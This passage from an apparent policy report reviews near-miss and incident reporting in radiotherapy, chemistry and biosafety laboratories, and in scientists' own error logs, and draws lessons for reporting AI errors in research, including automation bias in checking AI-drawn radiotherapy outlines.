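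The codes for steps transfer least well. Every transfusion goes through roughly the same sequence, from sample to laboratory to bedside, so a hospital can say that catching an error before testing is better than catching it afterwards. A sequencing facility that runs the same pipeline every week could use such codes. But a researcher may clean the data, run an analysis, find something odd and clean the data again, perhaps with an agent doing several of these things at once, so "before analysis" has no clear meaning. Researchers who work this way would do better to record whether the error had reached a private note, a shared script, an experiment or a submitted manuscript when somebody caught it.

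## Radiotherapy reports and the rating of potential harm

Radiotherapy resembles AI-assisted research in that software proposes something complicated, and people have to find its faults before anyone acts on it. Staff first scan the patient, a step called simulation, and outline the tumour and nearby organs. Planning software then works out how the beams can deliver the prescribed dose. A medical physicist checks the plan, and therapists check the patient's position before treatment. If someone outlines the wrong area, the software can still produce a tidy plan for treating it.

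Most events that radiotherapy departments report never reach a patient, so someone has to judge which could have been serious. Transfusion services rate potential severity on three levels. Radiotherapy departments have tried many scales, and researchers have tested how closely people agree when they rate the same event.

### Who files and who reads the reports

The US Radiation Oncology Incident Learning System (RO-ILS) opened in June 2014. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) and the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO) sponsor it. In its first decade, more than 850 facilities enrolled and over 37,000 events were reported, according to ASTRO's *RO-ILS Celebrates 10 Years* (2024). Tomlinson (2025), in *Oops, We Did It Again*, gives totals for July 2025 of at least 45,942 events and 780 enrolled facilities, about 31% of those in the country. The facility count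 may be lower because some facilities left, or because the earlier figure includes every facility that ever joined. Participation was free until 2026, when ASTRO introduced an annual subscription. Several equipment makers, including Varian, help fund the system.

Anyone on the staff can file a report through a login shared by the whole department, so reporters can stay anonymous. The first form has fewer than ten questions. A designated colleague then investigates and records details including where in the workflow the error occurred and where it was found. A copy goes to the national database unless that colleague chooses to keep the event local.

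Clarity PSO, an organisation independent of ASTRO, manages the national database. An automatic triage system picks out high-priority events based on what clinics enter, and a council of 12 radiotherapy professionals reads them. The council doesn't receive the clinic's name or the exact dates, though a carelessly written narrative can reveal them.

By mid-2024 the RO-ILS database held 38,232 events, according to Clarity PSO's *Aggregate Data Report* (2024). Near misses, in the usual hospital sense, made up 16%. Another 24% had reached the patient, 19% were unsafe conditions, and 41% were operational problems that RO-ILS does not class as safety events.

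The volume is low for a system of this size. The database held 1,291 events from the second quarter of 2024, or about one and a half per enrolled facility, although late reviews may have added more. Reporting can also be very uneven. In a set of 82 events involving radioactive drugs, Tomlinson found that four of the 36 facilities reported about half. In the UK, every NHS radiotherapy provider contributes to a national system run by the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). UKHSA's *Biennial radiotherapy event data analysis and learning report number 9* covers 25,831 events from 2024 and 2025, or nearly 13,000 a year from a country with about a fifth of the US population.

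Joining a national system does not necessarily make staff report more. At the University of Vermont's medical center, Nelson, Roy and Wallace (2018) found that reports fell from an average of 8.9 to 6.7 a quarter after the center switched to RO-ILS, and that near misses fell from 78% to 34% of reports. The numbers are small, and the rate of reports per new patient did not change significantly.

### What the Patient Safety Act protects

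Clarity is a patient safety organization (PSO), a body that can collect reports under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act makes these reports legally privileged, so people who sue a clinic cannot obtain them, with limited exceptions. A clinic must sign a contract with a PSO before reporting to it.

ASTRO explains that the privilege covers material that a clinic develops for the PSO, such as the report itself and an analysis of the causes. It does not cover the patient's medical record, bills or other information that exists separately, even if the report repeats parts of it. Clinics must still report certain events to regulators. Litigants have challenged the Act in court, generally to obtain records that a state required clinics to report or keep, but ASTRO knew of no challenge that focused on radiotherapy.

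A similar law for research would protect the student's account of the dilution error and her laboratory's analysis of it, but not the chat log or the protocol. That limit seems sensible, because otherwise people could hide evidence by attaching it to a report. Universities might be slow to sign up, though. Private practices took a median of about two months to contract with Clarity, while university practices took four and a half. Most clinics that ASTRO asked about delays said the cause was internal.

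### What comes back to clinics

Clinics can search their own reports at any time and receive a summary of their data twice a year. They cannot search the national database, but the council and Clarity publish lessons from it. ASTRO's *RO-ILS Education* lists 22 case studies, nine themed reports, quarterly statistics up to the second quarter of 2026, and "great catches" that celebrate staff who stopped an error.

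Tomlinson counted only one urgent safety notice by July 2025, after nearly 46,000 events. NASA issues aviation alerts far more often, though they can concern a purely local fault. Even counting the case studies, a clinic that reports to RO-ILS has little chance of seeing its own case in a national publication, so most of the feedback reporters get has to come from their own department.

### Rating harm that did not happen

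Ezzell's training slides, *Severity Metrics*, compare the scales that radiotherapy departments have used. One older scale scored every near miss 0, because nothing had happened to the patient. In 2012, AAPM recommended that staff rate the harm that would have occurred if the error had reached the patient.

The choice greatly affects the rating. Suppose a patient has cancer in the left breast, staff simulate treatment of the right one, and a colleague notices the error during planning. This scores 0 on the older scale. Under AAPM's rule, the rater imagines nobody noticed. The healthy breast would then receive the radiation and the tumour would not, so the cancer could come back or spread. Ezzell rates this "life-threatening", a category that includes possible recurrence after too low a dose.

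The UK's classification takes a third approach and makes "good catch" a separate level. UKHSA's *Triannual RTE analysis and learning report issue 49* put 986 events (23.1%) at that level between December 2025 and March 2026. The level records that someone caught the error, but it does not distinguish a typing mistake from nearly treating the wrong breast.

A five-level index from the University of Washington also considers which checks remained:

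| Score | Potential harm | Criteria (any one is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No risk to later steps; no bearing on safety or quality |
| 2 | Mild | May make other errors more likely; distress or inconvenience only |
| 3 | Moderate | Makes critical errors more likely; temporary pain; departure from best practice with no obvious clinical effect |
| 4 | Severe | Few barriers left to stop the problem; possible clinical effect that is not critical |
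| 5 | Critical | Hardly any barriers left; possible critical effect |

A single score is convenient, but here it combines two questions. A 5 can mean either that the error would have been disastrous or that almost no other safeguard remained to stop it, and the two cases call for different remedies.

The Mayo Clinic's department in Arizona keeps such questions apart by giving each event three scores from 1 to 5. Ezzell works through an example:

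| Question | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How large would the dose error have been? | 30%, which falls in the band from 25% to 100% | 4 |
| How often might it recur? | In about 1% of similar cases | 3 |
| When did someone find it? | At the first session, before treatment | 3 |

The three scores are written side by side, so the event is rated 433. Risk analysts often multiply such scores, which would give 36, but multiplication can rank trivial problems above serious ones. An error that could do severe harm but is rare and easy to catch would get 5 (5 × 1 × 1), while a trivial error that always recurs and always escapes detection would get 25 (1 × 5 × 5). Written side by side, the same scores give 511 and 155, so the serious error ranks higher. The drawback is that the first digit overrides the others, so the rare, easily caught error at 511 also outranks one at 455, which is nearly as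 harmful, certain to recur and found only after treatment.

Detailed scales are also a lot of work for busy people. Most early RO-ILS reports lacked ratings of dose or toxicity. Since 2016 the national form has used a simpler scale, which rates the event's risk to patient safety as mild, moderate or severe.

### Disagreement, hindsight and exaggeration

People agree much more about what happened in an event than about the harm it could have caused. Kapur, Evans and colleagues (2016), in *Veracity of Data Elements in Radiation Oncology Incident Learning Systems*, asked volunteers to enter the same 12 events in a test version of RO-ILS, and 48 people from 21 institutions finished. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.781 for the type of event and 0.777 for contributing factors, but only 0.326 for the likelihood of harm. On a question with five options, a kappa of 0.326 would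 mean two raters chose the same answer about 46% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Trainees agreed less than experienced staff across the whole form, which matters for research because students and postdocs would file many of the reports.

Better descriptions may help raters agree. *Inter-Rater Variability in Classification of Incidents in a New Incident Reporting System* (2015) found that three raters differed widely, but were more consistent for incidents with longer narratives.

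Knowing how an event ended can also distort people's judgement of it. Kundu, Jung and colleagues (2019) gave 95 members of a radiotherapy department six versions of a story about a patient who might have a pacemaker and so need a cardiologist's clearance before radiation. In one version a routine check found the pacemaker, in another someone checked by chance, and in others nobody checked and luck decided the outcome. Respondents were more likely to report the versions that came closer to harm. Staff may therefore rarely report problems caught by a routine check, even though other clinics might want to copy that check.

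In the same survey, only 15% of respondents said they would mind if someone submitted an incident about them, but 45% assumed that others would mind. Telling staff about this difference might make them less reluctant to report, although respondents may have claimed to be more relaxed than they would be in practice.

AAPM's rule can also lead raters to exaggerate potential harm, because it has them assume that every remaining check would have failed. In the wrong-breast case, the physicist's review and the therapists' checks were still to come, and one of them might well have caught the mistake. Liszewski (2020), in *A prioritization framework for the analysis of near misses in radiation oncology*, observes that evidence linking a failed process to potential harm is often lacking. The rule is still useful for choosing which reports to read first, because reading a few too many takes little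 extra time. But adding up the ratings to claim how many lives a reporting system had saved would be misleading.

Staff might also inflate ratings to get attention for a problem, but the national figures show no obvious sign of it. Between 2018 and mid-2024, clinics rated only 1% to 4% of each quarter's events as severe. Clarity PSO (2024) also found that clinics rated 5% of events in specialised treatments as severe, compared with 2% in routine ones, which is a plausible difference. These figures can't show whether any individual rating is right.

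Experts can avoid hindsight by rating possible errors in advance, but they can only rate the errors they think of. In a study of stereotactic body radiotherapy planning, a multidisciplinary group listed 63 ways in which planning could go wrong. The department's reporting system held 33 near misses from the same process, and the group had not anticipated 13 of them. Three of those 13 were rated severe or critical.

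Potential harm would be even harder to rate in research than in radiotherapy, because research has no fixed endpoint like harm to the patient. One rater might trace the dilution error only as far as the next morning's plates, and another as far as publication. Both ratings are defensible, so a form would have to specify the endpoint. Raters would have to speculate less if that endpoint were the next irreversible step, such as using up a sample or submitting a paper, rather than the worst case.

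### A department that asked for every problem

Leaders at the main hospital of a Colorado health system asked staff to report anything suboptimal, however small, and put a short form on computers throughout the department. Schubert, Petit and colleagues (2018), in *Implementation and operation of incident learning across a newly‐created health system*, counted 631 reports in 23 months from a staff of just over 80. That is about four per person each year, or about 80 a quarter in total, many times what the average facility sends to RO-ILS.

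Operational problems, such as scheduling clinic visits, made up 36% of the reports, and unsafe conditions, such as a rushed start after planning delays, made up 34%. Only 15% concerned incidents or near misses involving the treatment dose.

A committee with members from each staff group reviewed every report and took more than 160 actions. Of these, 97 only raised awareness, for example through a talk at a staff meeting, and 63 changed practices or resources. Staff improved the simulation process to prevent treatment of the wrong side of the body, and the department stopped performing myelograms, a spinal imaging procedure that had caused staffing problems.

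Reports about treatment doses made up only about 95 of the 631 reports but led to 45 of the 63 changes, or roughly one change for every two reports. The remaining 536 or so led to 18 changes, or one for every 30. Part of this difference reflects the committee's decision to put patient safety first when it found it could not respond to everything. Still, a stricter threshold would have avoided much of the reading and lost fewer than a third of the changes.

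Only 8% of the changes were of the most reliable kind, such as automation or a physical stop that prevents a wrong action. Nearly half were rules, policies or training. Schubert and colleagues say it is difficult to tell from the first two years whether the department became safer.

Another department used its own form, on which staff could rate the potential severity of near misses. Swanson, Cavanaugh and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Incident Reporting in a Hospital-Based Radiation Oncology Department*, found that reports rose from 1.8 to 9.3 a month. They suggest that the rating encouraged staff to report good catches. But the department also held 50 training sessions in six months, and its medical director openly described his own near misses, so the rating may have contributed little.

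A department can also match the form to the seriousness of the event. *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy* describes a department that uses an anonymous four-item form for minor near misses and a 22-item form that includes names for serious events. Minor near misses therefore take little effort to report, but the reporter has to judge the severity before choosing a form.

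### AI outlines and the people who check them

In many radiotherapy departments, AI now draws the first outline of the organs that the beams should avoid. Staff at the University of Pennsylvania use AI outlines in all routine cases, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*.

Little public evidence shows how often staff catch mistakes in these outlines before treatment. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning*, guidance for the NHS in England, calls for more evidence on errors and adverse events associated with the tools. The RO-ILS form won't easily supply that evidence because it doesn't record AI use directly. ASTRO's *RO-ILS Data Elements* (2025) has a code for incorrect outlines and a field for the make and model of any equipment involved, but no question about whether AI played a part, so an analyst would have to infer that from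 the product or the written account of the event.

In *Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training*, eight staff members from two institutions reviewed 41 incidents from 2024 involving Ethos, a Varian system that adapts the plan to the patient's anatomy on the day of treatment. They classified the causes as patient-related, user-related or system-related. These categories are more useful than a single label for AI errors, because automated software can produce a sound plan from a wrong instruction. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* that a user's mistake can enter early in an automated workflow, so they tested physicists' reviews on plans with wrong prescriptions or non-standard safety margins around the target.

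Departments can also study corrections without asking anyone to file a report, by comparing the AI's outline with the one staff approve. Mason, Doherty and colleagues did this for 1,255 patients over 18 months in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation* (2025). The average similarity score, on which 1 means that the two outlines match, started at 0.87 and rose, so staff were changing less. Staff may have learned which edits were unnecessary or stopped looking as carefully.

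Doolan's *Detecting automation bias* found signs of the less comforting explanation. Three of four staff members corrected outlines of the brain less than the department had when it first tested the software. After Doolan presented the findings, one person's average similarity score fell from 0.95 to 0.66 within ten days, which suggests that this person had been accepting outlines that needed work. This is only one person over a very short period, but it illustrates how a log of edits can reveal that people are catching a smaller share of errors, which a count of reports would not show. A research group could similarly compare AI-written scripts with the versions it finally ran. It would still need written reports for the serious edits, because the comparison would not show which edits mattered.

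### From the clinic to the manufacturer

Correcting one patient's plan does not fix a fault in the software, so other clinics that use it remain exposed. The RO-ILS form includes a question about whether the clinic has told, or expects to tell, the manufacturer or the US Food and Drug Administration. Its list of contributing factors includes a clinic's failure to report problems to the vendor and a vendor's failure to share safety issues in time.

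The system's one safety notice shows how a report can reach manufacturers indirectly. A clinic reported an error in heterogeneity corrections, which adjust a dose calculation for tissues of different density. According to ASTRO's *RO-ILS Safety Notice* (2020), the error had affected several patients and was difficult to detect. The council published the contributing factors, lessons for clinics and considerations for equipment and software vendors. Such general advice leaves each vendor to decide whether its product has the problem, whereas NASA reported the wrong altitude on an arrival chart directly to the chart's publisher.

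Privilege also complicates direct contact with a manufacturer. The RO-ILS form includes federal advice that clinics should keep separate records of information they need outside the protected system. A clinic that wants a manufacturer to investigate may therefore have to document the same fault twice. A research system with legal privilege could reduce this problem by splitting each report from the start. The developer could receive the model's version, the input and the output, while the account of who missed the error and why would stay protected.

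## Near-miss reporting in chemistry and biosafety laboratories

Most of the people who would report AI errors in research are students, postdocs and principal investigators. Universities already ask them to report spills, cuts and near misses at the bench, so laboratory safety programmes give the most direct evidence of how they respond to such requests. Biosafety laboratories, which handle viruses, bacteria and toxins, also make it possible to compare voluntary and compulsory reporting, because Canadian law requires some reports that American universities mostly leave to local policy.

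### A national system that never appeared

In *Safe Science*, the National Research Council recommended a central, anonymous system for reporting incidents and near misses in academic laboratories, to be set up by the American Chemical Society, the Association of American Universities, the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities and the American Council on Education. The system would link reports to the scientific literature, which might have let a chemist looking up a reaction see what had gone wrong with it elsewhere. Principal investigators would require their students to use the system, but they would have had trouble enforcing this because they couldn't tell which students had filed anonymous reports.

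Hill, who worked on safety for the ACS, welcomed the idea. He told Scientific American that the society followed press coverage of laboratory accidents but usually found it incomplete, and rarely obtained reports from universities.

The four organisations do not appear to have built the system. APLU instead advised each university to set up its own process, and listed separate schemes at Texas Tech, Washington, Wisconsin and elsewhere. The ACS Division of Chemical Health and Safety (2020) offered a form for collecting lessons from injuries, losses and near misses. The Laboratory Safety Institute, a training organisation, later published a dashboard of laboratory incidents. *Link to the Lab Incident Dashboard* (Taylor, 2025), a message from the institute's director to a chemical safety mailing list, invited chemists to add to the dashboard by scanning a QR code. Taylor was still finding mistakes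 in the first version.

Proposals for American biosafety laboratories have been no more successful. *Biological Laboratories*, a 2010 study by the US Government Accountability Office, identified three key areas for a reporting system: analysis, reporter protections and incentives, and feedback. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) cited the Dulles crash that led to aviation's reporting system and complained that the US had no comprehensive record of near misses in high-containment laboratories. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* later found that nobody had created an anonymous, voluntary and non-punitive reporting system for the most dangerous agents.

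### Accidents that principal investigators never hear about

Many laboratory accidents go unreported even within the research group. *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* (Prpich and Unnerstall, 2022) cites survey figures from a 2020 review by Ménard and Trant. Of 2,400 scientists, 30% had witnessed an injury that needed medical attention, and 15% had been injured themselves. Among those involved in an accident or injury, 25–38% did not tell their principal investigator.

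*Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* compared workers' questionnaire answers at a Brazilian institute with the official accident records. The workers described 29 accidents but had not officially reported 13 of them (44.8%). The sample is small, but these accidents were bites, burns and cuts, which are harder to overlook than near misses, so the share of near misses that go unreported is probably higher.

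A recent survey at the University of Cincinnati gives a more encouraging picture. *From Survey to Action* (Raju, Utrecht and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 245 people who worked in research laboratories, and 68% said their laboratory documented near misses. That figure doesn't measure how many near misses laboratories recorded, since a laboratory that recorded only one all year could count. Faculty made up 40% of the respondents, and about 60% of the faculty spent fewer than ten hours a week in the laboratory, so many may not have known what happened there.

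Raju and colleagues also asked about training, audits and perceived safety, but they do not report whether laboratories that documented near misses differed on any of these. They found no significant link between how much training people had completed and whether they thought their laboratory was safe. Of the respondents, 96% thought their laboratory was safe, although 52% described work of moderate or high risk. Graduate students were less likely than faculty to call their laboratory safe, a gap similar to the one between residents and senior surgeons in Kentucky.

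### Departments that asked for more reports

Prpich and Unnerstall's department, chemical engineering at the University of Virginia, used to receive about three reports of incidents and near misses a year. It then told everyone to report every event, however minor, added a reporting button to its safety website, and put QR codes in laboratories. Staff now compile the reports weekly and investigate them in proportion to their severity. Each departmental seminar opens with a short "safety moment", in which students sometimes describe a reported incident.

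Reports rose to between three and five a month, or 12 to 20 times the old rate. The department's number of graduate students had increased only about two and a half times in seven years, so growth cannot explain most of the rise. The result is encouraging for AI reporting because these were ordinary students and faculty, and the changes cost little. Still, the figures come from the people who ran the programme, and there was no comparison department. The figures also don't separate near misses from accidents or show whether injuries became rarer.

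The department had started an earlier safety programme about 30 years before, after a potentially serious incident involving a graduate student working alone with toxic chemicals. It introduced a safety manual, a committee, an annual seminar and a yearly student prize of $1,000, but the programme weakened as the faculty who had sponsored it retired or moved on. Prpich and Unnerstall credit much of the revival to a retired oil and gas executive the department hired. Reporting in Toronto's transfusion service also depended on a few people, and a university that introduces a reporting form without paying anyone to look after it can expect the same decline.

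After a gas cylinder rolled off a cart and injured someone in 2006, Berkeley Lab's materials division started a yearly competition to reward near-miss reports. Cylinders had rolled off that cart before, but people had worked around the problem instead of reporting it. Students and postdocs choose the winner by applause, and the grand prize is cash.

The 2012 winner had found coolant leaking from a machine, closed the valves, mopped up and left a note explaining what he had done. Months later, inspectors noticed that he had removed a metal cover and exposed a live high-voltage transformer, which meant he had been mopping up water beside it. The story shows how a person can create one hazard while fixing another. But no check protected him, so the event was a lucky escape rather than a near miss.

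Berkeley Lab gives no counts of reports, so the competition is weaker evidence than the hospital trials of rewards. Audiences may also applaud the funniest story more than the most dangerous one, for example a leaking machine more than a misplaced decimal point.

The University of Minnesota, by contrast, keeps reporters anonymous. Its "Learning Experience Reports" briefly describe an incident or near miss and what people did about it, and anyone can browse them. Raju and colleagues cite a study by Kou and colleagues of reports from chemistry, chemical engineering and materials science between 2014 and 2019, which found that near-miss reports prompted open discussions in laboratories. Witnesses could also file reports, so in the dilution case, the colleague who questioned the volume could have reported the error without waiting for the student.

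Other universities send lessons back in different ways. Purdue University emails *Lessons learned* to chemical engineering staff and students every quarter. One high-containment laboratory presented its incident analyses to its workers in two training exercises. *Incident reporting and biosafety training in a BSL-3 select agent facility* (2014) reports that the workers' involvement led to better ways of preventing repeat incidents.

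The lessons vary in quality. Boston University's *BU Agent Incident Reporting Summary April to June 2025* (2025) describes an undergraduate who cut a thumb with a pipe cutter and recommends holding the tube with a clamp, which any laboratory could copy. For an employee who tripped, it gives only the general advice to work more slowly.

CSSO (2022), the newsletter of a chemistry students' safety group at the University of Texas, calls the university's anonymous near-miss portal a valuable tool. But it adds that incidents can seem to disappear into a "black hole" because the safety office shares them only selectively with students.

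### What biosafety officers record, and why workers stay silent

Biosafety officers oversee work with dangerous organisms in laboratories rated from containment level 1 to 4. In *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, Manheim reports answers from 60 officers, collected through a professional mailing list. All but one oversaw a level 2 laboratory, and 41 oversaw a level 3. None listed a level 4 laboratory, though Manheim suspects that some deliberately left one out.

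Of the 60 officers, 58 said their laboratories required workers to report exposures to at least some pathogens. Rules on near misses were looser. Thirty-three officers said recording them was internal policy only, 16 called it a best practice, two said it was a legal requirement, and four said they kept no such records.

Most reports stayed inside the institution, so one university would rarely learn of a near miss at another. Reports went to the biosafety officer in 51 cases, to a biosafety committee in 35, and to senior management in 35. Of the 41 officers with level 3 laboratories, 14 said that at least some reports went to a national agency. Three of the other 19 officers said the same.

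Forty-nine officers agreed that workers understood the importance of reporting for their own safety. The same number agreed that workers also had reasons to keep quiet:

| Reason for silence | Officers who chose it (of 49) |
|---|---|
| Loss of funding | 29 |
| Loss of a job | 25 |
| Reporting is complicated or difficult | 25 |
| Social pressure | 24 |

The most common explanation for unreported near misses in research labs is that one report might endanger a grant that supports several people. Even colleagues who have nothing against the reporter may therefore prefer that the incident stay quiet. Hospitals differ because a nurse's mistake seldom threatens the pay of everyone on the ward.

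One officer guessed that workers reported far fewer than 5% of near misses, but perhaps more than 95% when the work involved especially dangerous pathogens. The contrast is plausible, because workers take more notice of a slip that could kill them. Another officer said that replacing a punitive culture with an understanding one had encouraged reporting but had not removed workers' fear of losing their jobs.

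Manheim puts the response rate at roughly 9%, and the officers described workers' motives second-hand. Officers at institutions with poor reporting may also have been less likely to answer. The survey is better evidence of what kinds of obstacles exist than of how common they are.

### Canada's compulsory reports

Canadian law requires licensed facilities to report exposures to pathogens and toxins in all but the least dangerous of four risk groups. They report to Laboratory Incident Notification Canada (LINC), which the Public Health Agency of Canada has run since December 2015. LINC covers more than 1,000 facilities, including hospitals, universities and companies. After each exposure, the facility must also send a follow-up report with the causes and what it has done about them.

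*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) covers the latest full year. LINC received 185 reports, roughly one for every six licences. Investigations confirmed 71 exposures, which affected 132 people. One infection was confirmed and two were suspected.

Facilities could give several causes for each exposure:

| Cause | Share of confirmed exposures |
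|---|---|
| Human factors (a mistake or a broken rule) | 62.0% |
| Operating procedures (missing, unsuitable or not followed) | 38.0% |
| Equipment | 33.8% |
| Training | 32.4% |
| Management and oversight | 28.2% |
| Communication | 25.4% |
| Other | 15.5% |

The top two categories overlap. If a technician skips a step in a written procedure, one facility might attribute this to human factors and another to the procedure, so the ranking deserves the same caution as SHOT's ranking of primary causes in transfusion.

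The written accounts suggested more specific remedies. Tran and colleagues found that people often opened or examined culture plates on an ordinary bench instead of in a safety cabinet, without knowing that the plates held a more dangerous organism. A laboratory can respond by having people open and examine plates in a cabinet before anyone has identified the organism.

Reports reached the agency a median of five days after the incident, the shortest delay since 2020. But the annual report for 2024 came out in December 2025, so a lesson from January 2024 took nearly two years to appear in it. The agency also reaches laboratories through webinars, bulletins and inspections. An AI reporting system would need quicker channels too, because a laboratory may change models several times in two years.

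The trend is hard to interpret, even with a legal duty to report and a count of licences. Confirmed exposures rose from 61.5 to 67.5 per 1,000 licences between 2023 and 2024. Tran and colleagues suggest that this rise happened because laboratories had returned to normal after the pandemic and become more familiar with reporting. Over the same period, the total number of reports fell from 207 (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*).

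### What a legal duty brings in

LINC collects data that no American campus scheme can offer, including standardized causes and a national denominator for calculating rates. It also gets reports from universities, which the ACS had struggled to do. Academic facilities accounted for 32 of the 63 confirmed exposures in 2023.

Canada's legal duty to report laboratory incidents mainly brings in reports of errors that exposed someone. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts, from 2016 to 2022, 361 confirmed exposures and 355 confirmed non-exposures, the closest category to near misses. Prpich and Unnerstall reproduce a "safety triangle", a diagram often used in industry, that shows ten near misses for every minor injury. The ratio is only illustrative, but near misses in laboratories very likely outnumber exposures by far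 more than the Canadian figures suggest.

Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026) found in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* that 96.6% of the 1,058 people affected by recorded exposures between 2016 and 2024 did not develop an infection. In hospital terms, most of these exposures were no-harm incidents.

An anonymous survey in Belgium covering 2007 to 2012 uncovered many previously unknown events, according to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*. The researchers extrapolated to about 1,000 possible events a year, more than five times the number of reports LINC received in 2024 from Canada, a much larger country. The survey used a looser definition and included clinical laboratories that may fall outside Canada's rules, so the true gap could be much smaller. Still, people will apparently disclose events in an anonymous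 survey that they have not reported to an authority.

Voluntary schemes pick up a wider variety of events. Entries in Berkeley Lab's competition included a hot plate that was on "high" when its switch was set to "off" and a chemical in the wrong kind of container. A law about exposures would not have required anyone to report either. However, voluntary schemes depend on enthusiasm and rarely have a denominator for calculating how often events occur.

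A legal duty to report would do little for near misses involving AI. A worker who has inhaled a pathogen needs testing and perhaps treatment, so reporting helps the worker as well as the regulator. The student in the dilution case had no such need, and the duty would mainly burden people honest enough to obey it. Compulsory reporting makes more sense for AI errors that injure someone at the bench, because there is a clear event and often a medical record.

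### Supervisors, short contracts and safety offices

Many universities send reports through supervisors, whom students may least want to tell. The University of Georgia's *Biohazardous Laboratory Incident response* requires employees to report potential biohazardous incidents to their immediate supervisor, who must notify the biosafety office. The University of Utah also asks staff to report near misses to their supervisors. Telling a supervisor gets help quickly after a spill, but a student's supervisor is often the principal investigator, who will later write her references.

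Funding makes students more dependent on their supervisors. The National Research Council describes research groups as "fiefdoms" in which a student's pay may come from the principal investigator's grant, and suggests that separating pay from the grant could improve safety. Students also want to finish quickly; as one put it, "time is thesis." A student who reports an AI error could lose time and the supervisor's confidence, and reporting may be even more awkward if the supervisor recommended the tool.

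Some universities let people report without going through their supervisor. At Virginia Tech, people who are injured or exposed can complete the accident report themselves if the supervisor does not do so in time. At Minnesota, people who are uncomfortable approaching their principal investigator can use an anonymous university channel or contact the health and safety office, though contacting the office isn't anonymous.

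Leaving out the reporter's name may not keep a report anonymous in a group of six people. The University of Pittsburgh's chemistry department has an anonymous online form for near misses, but the printable version asks who was involved, who else was there, who the supervisor is, and when and where it happened. Those details help an investigator but would identify almost anyone. The department admits that its researchers do not regularly report or share near misses.

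Short contracts create a different problem, because newcomers may not recognise a near miss, and people who report one may have left by the time the report leads to a change. *Analysis of injury data to improve safety and training* (2017) reports that students accounted for 40.9% of laboratory injuries at Iowa State University between 2001 and 2014. In LINC's 2024 data, the students exposed had a median of zero years' laboratory experience, compared with 8.5 years for technicians. Iowa State has begun using near misses and stories in its training, so new students learn some of what departing students knew.

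Research groups also follow different protocols. When Virginia's department revised its safety manual, it had to consult every faculty member about the risks of their work. A report about one group's chemical reaction may be of little use to other groups, which is one reason campus bulletins tend to give general advice about gloves and clamps. Reports of AI errors may be useful to more groups, because groups with different protocols often use the same assistant.

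The last difficulty is that on many campuses, unlike in aviation, the office that offers help and receives reports also inspects laboratories. At Cincinnati, 89% of respondents who knew about safety audits found them helpful, but some complained of an adversarial tone. The National Research Council found that principal investigators may see inspections by outsiders as a barrier to their research and a violation of their academic freedom. Virginia Tech's biosafety officer must report every violation of the national rules on genetic research to a university committee, which must report significant problems to the National Institutes of Health within 30 days. An officer with that duty cannot promise to keep a researcher's account confidential.

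## How scientists report their own mistakes

Few AI errors in research cause physical accidents such as spills or cuts. Most are wrong facts, mislabelled data or faulty code, and campus safety offices don't collect reports of those. Some laboratories have started to log such errors themselves. Studies of scientists who admitted a mistake after publication give some idea of how much people who report errors have to fear from colleagues.

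### Laboratories that keep a log

A graduate student in a psychology laboratory once stored a number as the wrong type in a program that ran experiments, so the program never warned participants who answered too quickly. The mistake may have affected several months of data. When it was discovered, the student felt sick and thought the mistake was his alone. But his supervisor had chosen the programming language, C, because the supervisor knew it well, and newcomers to C tend to make this kind of mistake. The laboratory switched to more forgiving software.

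In *Minimizing Mistakes in Psychological Science*, Rouder, Haaf and Snyder (2019) treat mistakes as failures of the laboratory rather than of one person. They borrow the idea from what management researchers call high-reliability organisations, which keep looking for weak points before something goes wrong, in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. These organisations take near misses as seriously as errors with consequences. When someone in the laboratory makes a mistake, the group fills in a form together at its meeting. The form has boxes for the problem, the possible solutions, the chosen solution and the reason for it, and any change in laboratory policy.

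The laboratory also automatically records the room, experimenter and settings of every session. When a keyboard stuck for about three weeks, the group could find all the affected data. A laboratory that logged which AI model wrote each script could do the same after discovering a fault in the model.

Rouder and colleagues' only evidence that their practices work is their own experience. Everyone at the meeting also knows whose mistake is on the form. That may be fine under a supervisor who admits their own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong language, but many students have supervisors who don't.

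A neuroscience department of about 100 people in Berlin put printed error sheets in all its laboratories but received few reports. Staff explained that the sheets didn't guarantee anonymity and that people feared punishment. In 2014 the department introduced an anonymous online form, which Dirnagl, Przesdzing and colleagues (2016) describe in *A Laboratory Critical Incident and Error Reporting System for Experimental Biomedicine*. Typical reports concern mislabelled solutions, mix-ups in assigning animals to groups, and data lost when an instrument failed to save them. At first, about half the reporters refused to let anyone outside the quality team see their reports, but for more than a year up to mid-2016, every reporter agreed to share them.

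The Berlin department receives one or two reports a month, so the average member files one every four to eight years. The Colorado radiotherapy department that asked staff to report every problem got about four reports per person each year. The Berlin form very probably misses most of what goes wrong, but the department has time to deal with the reports it gets. Analysing, discussing and announcing each one takes about 40 minutes, or 8 to 16 hours a year (more if one counts the time of everybody in the meeting). Dirnagl and colleagues say that every report has led to some preventive measure, although they haven't measured whether errors became rarer. The department was still using the form when Kurreck, Castaños-Vélez and colleagues published *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing* in 2020.

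Technicians and laboratory managers were the largest groups of active reporters, while many students and postdocs only read the reports. A log for AI errors would need more students and postdocs to file reports, since they write much of the analysis code.

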